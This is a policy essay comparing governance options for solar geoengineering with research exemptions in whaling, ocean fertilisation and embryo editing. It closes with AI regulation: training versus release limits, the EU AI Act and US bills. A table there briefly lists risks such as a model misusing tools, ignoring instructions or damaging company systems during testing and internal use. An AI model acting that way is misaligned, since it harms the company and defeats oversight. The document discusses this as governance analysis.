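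Make Sunsets is much smaller and less patient. It launched its first balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, later moved to Nevada and California, and sells "cooling credits" to private customers. Its founder, Luke Iseman, told Noema in *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". When the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information in April 2025, the company disclosed that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). By the Pinatubo scaling used earlier, that would produce about a fiftieth of the forcing at Parson and Keith's lower threshold. The launches continued until at least February 2026, but *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that the company had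 13 months of cash left.

### How each rule would affect them

The table assumes that the countries where the companies work have joined the agreement and passed laws to carry it out.

| Measure | Stardust | Make Sunsets |
|---|---|---|
| No public money for development | Investors can still pay, but government development contracts stop | No effect |
| No outdoor experiments | Outdoor tests stop; laboratory work continues | Launches stop if they count as experiments |
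| No patents | Competitors can copy the particle | Little effect |
| No government use of technology developed by others | No government customers | No effect |
| Deployment moratorium with a research exemption | Development continues; sales have to wait | Launches probably too small to count |

The non-use letter would hurt Stardust more than the letter's emphasis on public money suggests. Its commitment that governments will not deploy technologies "developed by third parties" would apply directly to Stardust, which plans to sell only to governments. Refusing patents would also hurt the company, which DW reported would seek a patent on its particle. Investors might still count on sales to countries that had not joined, and the United States, where the company is lobbying, would be the most valuable of these.

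A deployment moratorium would leave nearly all of Stardust's current work lawful. The company could keep making silica, improving its dispersal equipment and designing aircraft systems, and each review of the moratorium would be a chance to win customers. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) calls deployment premature but recommends "waiting on deployment, not waiting on the development of capabilities and practices". Three of its four authors work for Stardust, and the fourth, the law professor Matthew Waxman, advises the company.

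They propose four phases:

1. Researchers release minuscule amounts to test the particles and the instruments.
2. Two or three states inject marked particles and try to identify each other's in samples from the stratosphere.
3. More states take part, in amounts still too small for a detectable effect on the climate. They practise negotiating limits and catching a participant who breaks them on purpose.
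4. Governments or international bodies lead large tests that may affect the climate.

The non-use letter would forbid all four phases. A moratorium with a research exemption would allow the first and perhaps the second, and whether it allowed the third would depend on where deployment is taken to start. By the end of the third phase, the participating states would have tested equipment, trained staff and the beginnings of an operating organisation, which shows how lock-in might happen under a moratorium. Yahav and colleagues say that progress should stop if any phase fails, but they do not say who could enforce this.

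If public research ended while companies continued theirs, most of what governments knew about silica particles would come from the firm that wanted to sell them. Yanai Yedvab, Stardust's chief executive, has promised to open its work to independent validation, but that validation would need funding. The letter leaves it unclear whether public money could pay for safety tests of silica. An agreement that restricted public funding would need an explicit exception for checking companies' claims.

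Make Sunsets escapes most of the rules because it is too small. It needs no public money or government customers, and it lets others use its patented method without paying royalties, according to Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign group opposed to the technology. A ban on all outdoor releases or on the sale of cooling credits would stop it.

### Checking who complies

A ban on public funding is the easiest to check, because most governments publish their research budgets. The main exceptions are secret military programmes and simulations that look like ordinary climate modelling.

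To enforce a ban on experiments, governments would have to require permits, inspect sites and demand records from companies. They could not rely on outsiders to detect violations, since *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* (Smith, Alberola and colleagues, 2026) concludes that anyone could easily carry out small process experiments in secret. In spring 2026, Marianna Linz of the research organisation Reflective said contained outdoor tests by the company Stardust were supposed to begin that month, yet SRM360's *Stardust* lists their status, dates and location as undisclosed. Regulators know how much Make Sunsets released only because the company told them. A moratorium with a permit system would also have difficulty detecting experiments by anyone who did not apply for a permit.

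Deployment is harder to hide than research because it needs much more material. Smith and colleagues write that satellites already monitoring sulphur pollution could detect the plumes of gas soon after aircraft released them, and that observers could spot the aircraft. They conclude that other countries would notice long before a programme was large enough to affect their climates.

### How large could a secret deployment be?

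Lange, Niemeier and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments*, tested another method, which measures how much sunlight particles block as it passes through the edge of the atmosphere at sunrise and sunset. They simulated releasing 1 million tonnes of sulphur a year, an amount a fleet of aircraft could deliver, into the stratosphere above the equator. The instruments could distinguish the resulting layer from natural variation once it had reached a steady state, after about two years, but not in the first month. By the end of that month, the operators would have released about 170,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide.

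Other instruments should be better at detecting a release. Reflective describes a possible experiment that would release about a tenth of the roughly 300,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide that came from the 2024 eruption of Ruang in Indonesia. The experiment would not affect the climate, but satellites and instruments in the stratosphere could measure its effects for many months. However, the scientists running it would know when and where to look. A secret operator could spread the same amount over a year and several places, which would probably make it harder to detect.

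Judging by these figures, someone could release tens of thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and perhaps more than 100,000, before other countries were sure what was happening. This estimate is rough, and Smith and colleagues' plume detection might lower it. Such a release would be at most about 2 per cent of the yearly amount needed to cool the planet by 1°C, so it would hardly affect the climate. But it could exceed Parson and Keith's upper threshold of about 50,000 tonnes. Governments could therefore detect a release large enough to matter to the climate, but not always a smaller one that breached a strict moratorium.

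Solid particles could be harder to detect than sulphur. Silica gives off no sulphur dioxide, so satellites looking for sulphur plumes would miss it, and observers would have to rely on aircraft sightings or measurements of the particles. *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding* (Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposed satellite that could detect and monitor very weak injections. No satellite can do this as well now, or is likely to soon.

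Stardust proposes putting identifying marks in its particles. Yahav and colleagues would label each batch with trace elements or isotopes and add a second, secret signature at the factory to expose counterfeits. Inspectors could then tell whose particles they had collected even after the winds had mixed them, and any unmarked particles would reveal an undeclared programme. The idea has merits, but it requires manufactured particles instead of sulphate, so an inspection system built around it would favour Stardust's product. Kushnir and three co-authors repeated in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (December 2026) that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools that any decision would need. Governments also need to measure sulphate, which a country acting alone could more easily obtain.

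Detecting a release does not by itself stop anyone from carrying one out. Yahav and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty identified all six North Korean nuclear tests, but that the treaty has never entered into force. They also accept that the evidence in the air after a small secret release might not show who was responsible.

### Who could afford to deploy alone

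Stardust's $75 million would pay for less than a day and a half of cooling by 1°C at the UNEP panel's lowest cost estimate. To cool the planet by that much, Make Sunsets would have to release about 80 million times as much every year as it released in total up to 2025. Neither company could cool the planet without the support of a government or an enormously rich backer.

Deploying solar geoengineering would take more than money. Horton, Smith and Keith, in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (2025), considered a programme that would lower global temperatures by 1°C by the middle of the century. It would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft, which they think only ten states could provide. The operators would also have to withstand pressure from other countries, and only the United States and China could do that if opposition were strong. *Who could afford to geoengineer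 the planet?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, similarly reported that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the global temperature.

More people could carry out smaller efforts. SRM360 notes that a deployment over the polar regions could use modified existing aircraft at lower altitudes, though less efficiently, and that rich individuals could manage small deployments that would have little effect on the climate. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (2019), Reynolds and Wagner explored whether non-state actors might launch large numbers of small balloons. People selling or organising millions of launches would find it hard to stay unnoticed, even without a fleet of aircraft.

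A company is therefore most dangerous as a supplier. If Stardust succeeds, a powerful state could buy a finished system instead of spending years developing one. Neither the non-use agreement nor a moratorium would have much effect on deployment by the United States or China if those countries didn't join. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), a collection of studies of the countries and industries involved, warns that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from geoengineering. It describes their goals as unsettled but changing quickly, which gives other governments some reason to negotiate now.

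### Bans in Mexico and the United States

Some governments have acted without waiting for a treaty. After Make Sunsets' launches, Mexico announced in 2023 that it intended to ban solar geoengineering. The non-use campaign describes this as a ban on experiments, while Poulin describes it as a ban on deployment. The announcement doesn't settle which it would be, and three years later Poulin still reports only an intention. The announcement still led the company to move its launches to the United States, which shows how easily a small operator can avoid a national ban.

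Poulin's list of American state legislation, last updated in October 2025, contains 44 measures in 34 states, most of them bills that had not become law. Tennessee banned stratospheric aerosol injection in 2024, and Florida did so in 2025. The list also includes Nevada and New Mexico laws on cloud seeding, which is usually meant to produce rain or snow, not to cool the planet. Only two of the bills, in Maine and Texas, would explicitly have banned research as well as use.

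Poulin classes the Tennessee and Florida laws as bans on deployment, but their wording could also cover outdoor experiments. Both prohibit releasing substances into the air within the state for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. They set no minimum amount and make no exception for science. A team releasing a kilogram of particles to see whether they clump could argue that it was not trying to affect sunlight, but a cautious university might not want to test that argument in court. These laws are stricter than a deployment moratorium and, unlike the non-use letter, apply directly to private people. They are also narrower than the letter because they do not restrict funding, patents or computer models.

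The non-use campaign is motivated by concern about fair control of the climate, whereas many American bills reflect a belief in "chemtrails", the conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray toxic chemicals on the population. Poulin cites a 2017 study in which at least 10 per cent of Americans thought the theory completely true. Some bills also confuse solar geoengineering with weather modification. A legislature that misunderstands what it is banning may prohibit harmless work or allow dangerous work.

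There is little evidence yet of how the bans affect research. Harvard's balloon experiment and the Alameda cloud test ended for reasons other than the bans. State bans cannot keep particles out, because an operator in a state without a ban could inject sulphur that winds would carry over Tennessee within days.

### Why Africans disagree about research

African environment ministers have asked for an international mechanism to ensure non-use. The argument for this is that deployment might reduce rainfall in parts of Africa, and no African government could easily stop a powerful country from continuing. Poulin reports the concern that solar geoengineering is inherently unjust because no workable system of governance would give the global South the power to decide. Each African government would at least have a vote in negotiations over a ban, but could do little more than protest once another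 country had a deployment fleet.

Some African scientists fear that if research stops in their countries, they will have to rely on foreign laboratories to learn how a deployment would affect their rain and harvests. Their governments would then find it harder to question a company's claims, prove that another country had harmed them or explain why they refused to take part. A ban would not end this dependence if countries outside it continued their research. Kwesi Quagraine's objection to UNEP's subtitle reflected this concern.

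The ministers and the scientists could both get much of what they want. A government can oppose deployment and outdoor tests while training people to model the monsoon and examine satellite data. The remaining conflict is over who pays. The Degrees Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, funds 170 researchers on 37 projects in the global South, according to Poulin. If adopting the non-use letter's proposals ended public funding for modelling, African scientists would depend even more on foreign donors. A moratorium would let public agencies pay, but most of the money might still go to rich countries, as it does now. Under either rule, African governments would need a guaranteed share of the funding and free access to monitoring data.

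## How research exemptions have worked in other bans

A deployment moratorium can fail if a government or company that wants to continue describes its work as research. Governments have tried to ban commercial whaling, fertilising the ocean with iron, and editing genes that children inherit, while exempting research.

### Whaling under scientific permits

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. In 1982 it adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, which began with the 1985/86 Antarctic season. The treaty already had a research exemption, Article VIII, which lets any member government authorise its nationals "to kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research". The government may set whatever limit on numbers it "thinks fit". The treaty does not define scientific research. The commission's Scientific Committee comments on proposed permits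 but cannot refuse them.

Japan objected to the moratorium, which freed it from the rule, but withdrew its objection in 1986. The next season it started an Antarctic research programme, JARPA, which it replaced in 2005 with a larger one, JARPA II. The table uses figures from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*.

| Antarctic seasons | Basis for Japan's catch | Whales killed per season |
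|---|---|---|
| 1985/86–1986/87 | Commercial whaling under objection | 1,941 |
| 1987/88–2004/05 | JARPA | 241–452 |
| 2005/06–2013/14 | JARPA II | 103–866 |
| 2014/15 | None | 0 |
| 2015/16–2018/19 | A new research programme | 333–335 |

Japan killed about 17,600 whales under scientific permits between 1987 and 2019, including those taken in its North Pacific programmes. Iceland killed an average of 90 whales a year under the same exemption from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by five campaign groups.

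Even with its research exemption, the moratorium on commercial whaling greatly reduced the Antarctic catch. Japan and the Soviet Union together killed 4,969 whales there in 1986/87. A year later Japan killed 273 and the Soviet Union none. The exemption allowed a smaller hunt to continue, which preserved ships, crews and a market for whale meat. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which held Japan's permits, writes that a major focus of the programmes was collecting data to prepare for future commercial whaling. Critics of solar geoengineering research fear that a research programme would similarly prepare for deployment once governments lift a ban.

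Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. The judges had to decide whether JARPA II was really "for purposes of" scientific research, and the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a summary of the judgment, explains how they did it. They held that the answer could not depend simply on what the government issuing the permit believed. They then asked two questions:

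1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. Are its design and the way it operates, including the number of whales it kills, reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

The second question did not require the judges to rule on anyone's motives. Officials could have other reasons for wanting the programme, as long as the research objectives alone justified it. A government could sell the meat, but it could not kill extra whales to pay for the research. The judges declined to define scientific research and rejected Australia's four-part definition, which included peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work.

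JARPA II passed the first test and failed the second, by twelve votes to four. Japan had roughly doubled its target for minke whales to 850 a year without showing why the new objectives required it. It had also set annual targets of 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, but in seven seasons its ships killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. When catches fell far below the targets, Japan changed neither the targets nor the objectives and said it could still get meaningful results. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from living animals. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither related to the programme's objectives.

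Judge Yusuf dissented, calling it paradoxical to describe a programme broadly as scientific research and then find that it was not for purposes of research (International Court of Justice, 2014). But the majority's distinction makes sense, because a programme can produce some real science and still kill far more whales than the science needs.

The Court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits, but it saw no need to forbid future programmes. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. Then it started a new programme there with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2015 it withdrew disputes about marine living resources from the Court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not easily sue again.

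In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, as Hakai Magazine reported. Its Antarctic hunt ended, and its total catch fell from 640 whales in the last full year of research whaling to about 300 a year. The research exemption may have kept Japan in the treaty for three decades. With a stricter exemption, Japan might have left sooner or kept its original objection to the commercial whaling ban, as Norway did.

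### Iron in the ocean

Some scientists and companies hoped to slow climate change by adding iron to parts of the ocean that lack it. The iron makes plankton grow, the plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. Two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, cover the practice. *Marine geoengineering*, a page by the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), sets out the rules.

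In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol, which govern dumping at sea, decided that governments should allow ocean fertilisation only for "legitimate scientific research". The resolution was not legally binding, and the parties had not yet agreed how to decide which research was legitimate.

The first test came within months. In January 2009, German and Indian scientists sailed to the Southern Ocean for LOHAFEX, an experiment to fertilise 300 square kilometres of water with about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate. Campaigners said this would break international rules, and Germany's environment ministry also objected. The German research ministry suspended the experiment while the ship was at sea, asked for outside reviews, and let the team continue about two weeks later. That ministry was also supporting the research, so it was hardly independent, but the experiment still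 received more scrutiny than Japan's whaling permits had at home.

LOHAFEX shows how a research exemption can be useful. The iron produced a bloom, but small crustaceans ate much of it and little carbon sank. This result weakened the case for fertilising that part of the ocean, and scientists could not have obtained it under a ban on all experiments. They then ran no comparable experiment at sea for more than a decade. Disappointing results, political controversy and the new rules probably all contributed, so the pause is only weak evidence that research stops when the findings are bad.

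In 2010 the parties adopted a framework under which national governments assess projects themselves. Officials first check whether a project is genuine research, for example whether its scientists will submit to peer review and publish the results, and then assess the environmental risks.

Two years later, a private company, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, ignored this process. In July 2012 it used a chartered fishing vessel to spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific west of Canada's Haida Gwaii islands, about five times as much as LOHAFEX had used. A Haida village funded the release, hoping to restore its salmon and earn income from carbon credits. The company said it was also collecting scientific data. The Canadian authorities had not approved the release as research, and the public learned of it only months later. After the release, Canada opened an investigation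 and the London parties expressed grave concern.

In October 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rules binding. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), it would bar governments from allowing anyone to place matter in the sea for a geoengineering method listed in Annex 4, unless the listing says that they may issue a permit. Ocean fertilisation is the only method listed so far, and its listing allows permits for research but not for deployment. The amendment does not restrict unlisted methods, although IMO describes Annex 4 as a "positive list" of permitted methods.

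The amendment also bars economic interests from influencing a project's design, conduct or outcome, and nobody should gain financially from the experiment or its outcomes. Governments should consider advice from independent international experts in deciding on a permit, PortNews (2013) reported when the parties adopted the text, but the advice isn't binding.

Thirteen years later, the amendment is still not in force. Two-thirds of the parties have to accept it, and IMO's list from 2025 has nine acceptances: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Canada, where the breach took place, is not on the list. The Protocol had 43 parties in 2013, so 29 acceptances would have been enough then. It had 55 by the IMO's *46th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention* (2024), which raised the requirement to 37.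 Until enough governments accept the amendment, they can rely only on the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 and a statement in IMO's *LC 45/LP 18* (2023) that marine geoengineering other than legitimate research should be deferred.

According to IMO's 2025 *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the parties drew up a plan to win more ratifications for the amendment. They were also drafting assessment frameworks for other methods, including ways of making the sea or the clouds above it reflect more sunlight. If they add those methods to Annex 4 and the amendment enters into force, cloud brightening at sea could become the first kind of solar geoengineering with a binding research exemption. The parties also planned to discuss what the rule against financial gain means, because they had no common interpretation of it. The question is pressing now that companies are carrying out marine geoengineering.

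### Editing embryos without creating children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that the child and its descendants may inherit the change. No single treaty on the practice covers the whole world. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, which opposes the practice, reports that 29 countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty that prohibits it. Other countries have relied on their own laws and on statements by scientists.

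Most of these rules distinguish studying an edited embryo in a laboratory from implanting it in a woman. Duhaime-Ross (2015), in *Scientists shouldn’t edit the human gene pool, expert panel decides*, reports that an international summit in Washington concluded in December 2015 that using edited embryos to create a person would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about the risks. The organisers did not ask scientists to stop laboratory research.

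Britain and China both limited research on human embryos to the first 14 days of development and barred implanting the embryos, but Britain's rules were much firmer. Both limits were already law when Britain's fertility regulator first allowed a team to edit human embryos in 2016, and the regulator had to license each project in advance. China's limits were in guidelines from 2003 with no clear penalty.

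In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, writes that he made the claim during the second international summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong. The summit's organisers condemned it, according to the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019).

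He Jiankui crossed the line between laboratory work and clinical use, rather than stretching the research exemption as Japan did, and Chinese investigators said that he had forged the ethical approval. But he relied on an editing method that other laboratories had developed and tested lawfully, some of them on human embryos. Lawful research therefore gave him much of the capability, as critics of solar geoengineering research would expect. A ban on editing embryos would have slowed him less than one might think, because scientists developed the method mainly for other purposes, such as treating diseases in patients.

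After the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In March 2019, scientists and ethicists from seven countries had called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Yeager reported in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* that the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Royal Society supported a prohibition until an international framework was in place.

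The 2019 call kept the research exemption. Robert Lechler, then president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, said in the academy's *President's reaction* that he was pleased the call would not restrict laboratory research on embryos. Even after a very serious breach, leading scientists wanted a firmer rule against use and no new limits on research. That may have been the right response, but scientists have an interest in keeping research lawful.

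Embryo-editing research has since advanced. In June 2026, a Columbia University team reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA with less damage than earlier methods, on embryos it never intended to implant (Gefen 2026, *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*). Since 1996, the United States has refused federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but scientists with other funding have continued to do it. The non-use letter would likewise leave room for research with other funding.

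As embryo editing improves, the rule against using it comes under more strain. Knoepfler responded to the Columbia results by calling for a temporary moratorium on heritable editing, though he called the work exciting (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026). Three gene and cell therapy organisations had asked for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November, citing "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). Smith and Hunt add that there is little medical need for heritable editing (*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, 2026).

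Heritable gene editing still has no binding global rule. In October 2026 two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). National rules also remain unsettled. South Africa added a section on heritable editing to its research ethics guidelines in 2024, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national consultation on new guidance began in October.

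### When an exemption holds

These three cases are famous, and relevant here, partly because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often research exemptions fail. Exemptions that work well get little attention. Drug laws, for example, have long let licensed scientists study substances that nobody else may possess. But the three cases suggest which features of an exemption matter.

| Feature | Whaling | Ocean fertilisation | Heritable genome editing |
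|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge who can refuse | None until the 2014 judgment | None; governments assess projects | In some countries, such as Britain |
| Limit on method or scale | None in the treaty | Case-by-case assessment | No implantation; often a 14-day limit |
| Profit motive | Sale of meat | Hope of carbon credits | Companies promoting clinical use |
| What the prohibited act requires | A whaling fleet | One ship | One laboratory and a fertility clinic |

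*An outside judge* made the clearest difference. Japan issued its own research whaling permits for 27 seasons, despite years of criticism, and stopped its JARPA II programme only when the International Court of Justice ruled against it. The judges compared the programme's design with its stated aims, so they did not have to establish what anyone intended. That method would suit solar geoengineering well. But the ruling came nine seasons into the programme, and Japan could still start another. A body overseeing outdoor geoengineering experiments would need to rule on each one before it began. It would also need power over any successor project, or a team that lost its permit could apply again under a new name.

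*A limit on scale* would have to supplement that test. JARPA II failed partly because Japan could have learned as much by killing fewer whales, but a test of how aerosols affect the Indian monsoon would need decades of large injections. Such a test would be reasonable in relation to its objective even though it would also be a deployment. An exemption for solar geoengineering therefore needs a fixed ceiling that applies whatever the research question. Regulators would have to choose that ceiling, because atmospheric experiments have no natural boundary like the one in embryo research, where an embryo is either implanted or not.

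*A profit motive* gives people a reason to stretch the exemption. The London amendment has the strictest rule on this. Applied to solar geoengineering, it would exclude Make Sunsets, which sells credits for its releases. Its effect on Stardust would depend on how the London parties interpret financial gain, which they have yet to settle. The company could not test its own product outdoors if a patented particle counts as a financial gain from the outcomes of an experiment, but it could if only direct payments count. Removing profit would not have solved the problem with whaling, though, because the Japanese government wanted to be able to resume commercial hunting one day. A state that saw strategic value in solar geoengineering might run a research programme for a similar reason.

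Acts that one laboratory can carry out alone are the hardest to prevent. He Jiankui finished editing the twins' embryos before any authority outside his project could stop him, and the ship that dumped iron off Haida Gwaii was nearly as quick. Small releases of particles are just as easy to carry out, so a ban on them could often be enforced only by punishing people afterwards. However, a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide would do little harm, while the changes He made to the twins' DNA are permanent.

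Cooling the planet is more like whaling, because it would take a fleet and several years. Other governments would notice, but that may not be enough to stop a powerful state. Japan reported its catches to the International Whaling Commission every year, so other governments knew how many whales it was killing, but none brought a case until 2010.

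## Limiting AI training versus limiting AI release

Governments face a similar choice with artificial intelligence. They could limit training, the computation that produces an AI model, or allow training and control release, which makes the model available outside the company that built it. By late 2026, US lawmakers had proposed both kinds of rule, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, had called for limits that would apply before release.

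Limiting only the release of AI models resembles a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering, while limiting training is closer to the non-use agreement's restrictions on development. But a company can use a model internally as soon as training ends, without releasing it, and much of the dispute is about such use.

### From training to published weights

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

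| Step | What can go wrong | What people learn | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Thieves copy the weights; the model misuses tools while practising tasks | How fast abilities are growing | Yes, by deleting the weights, unless someone has copied them |
| Internal testing | The model acts on real computer systems | Whether it has dangerous abilities or ignores instructions | It can stop the test, but not always undo what the model did |
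| Internal use | The model damages the company's systems or speeds up work on a more dangerous successor | How it behaves on long, real tasks | It can withdraw the model, but keeps whatever the model helped to build |
| Limited access | Selected customers misuse the model or let others use it | Problems that the company's own staff missed | Yes, by cutting off access |
| Public release | Many people misuse the model; rivals copy its abilities | How it affects ordinary users and society | Partly, because it can withdraw the model but not the copied abilities |
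| Publication of weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards | What outside researchers find by studying the model directly | No |

The steps from training to release overlap. Developers test unfinished versions of a model, and late in training the model often practises with tools such as a web browser, so it can take actions before it is complete. A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

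Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. In July 2026, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to help AI companies share information about distillation attacks by foreign adversaries. Because of distillation, even releasing a model without its weights is partly irreversible, though much less so than publishing the weights.

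### Rules on release

The European Union's AI Act (2024) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models and systems that exist only for scientific research. Developers need no permit to use either exemption, whereas most research exemptions in other fields require scientists to have one.

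The Act does apply to training in one respect. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed a threshold of computation, normally 10²⁵ operations. But most duties depend on placing the model on the EU market. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction suggests that a model is not on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model only to help with its own research would probably not be subject to those duties.

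In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable ones), Roll Call reported. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for government access up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

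The June withdrawal shows that a government can reverse a release when the company runs the model on its own servers. It is harder to judge whether officials are using this power well. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders could not tell what standard a model had to meet.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December in a statement reprinted by Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system. Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers and would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.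 An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, was already meant to provide federal oversight of both "development and deployment". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, called it "a visibility bill at heart", because it mostly required transparency, audits and incident reports, though it also included an emergency power.

Support for a power to block releases has grown quickly. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted such a power, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Neither the MONITOR Act nor the FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws.

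A release rule also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would provide little protection. If release required approval, as in Schiff's bill, a late review would presumably delay the model, but companies would press the testers to hurry.

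### Limits on training and capability

The best-known early call to limit training was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies kept training and no government stopped them. The letter did not define "more powerful", much as the non-use letter did not define "development".

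In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban on precursor traits could cover models that people already use, as the article's title suggests. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

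The draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would slow development without stopping it. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing frontier models. Inputs such as computing power would be easier to check than capabilities. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, Hashim and colleagues note.

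Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards limits that apply earlier in development. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments test frontier models and block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower growth in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law to achieve this. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government could block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases, but only by following a well-defined procedure. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model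 to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI* that capability thresholds would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that the technology will bring great benefits. Others doubt the plan for opposite reasons. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", though he agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum and leave companies liable for harm.

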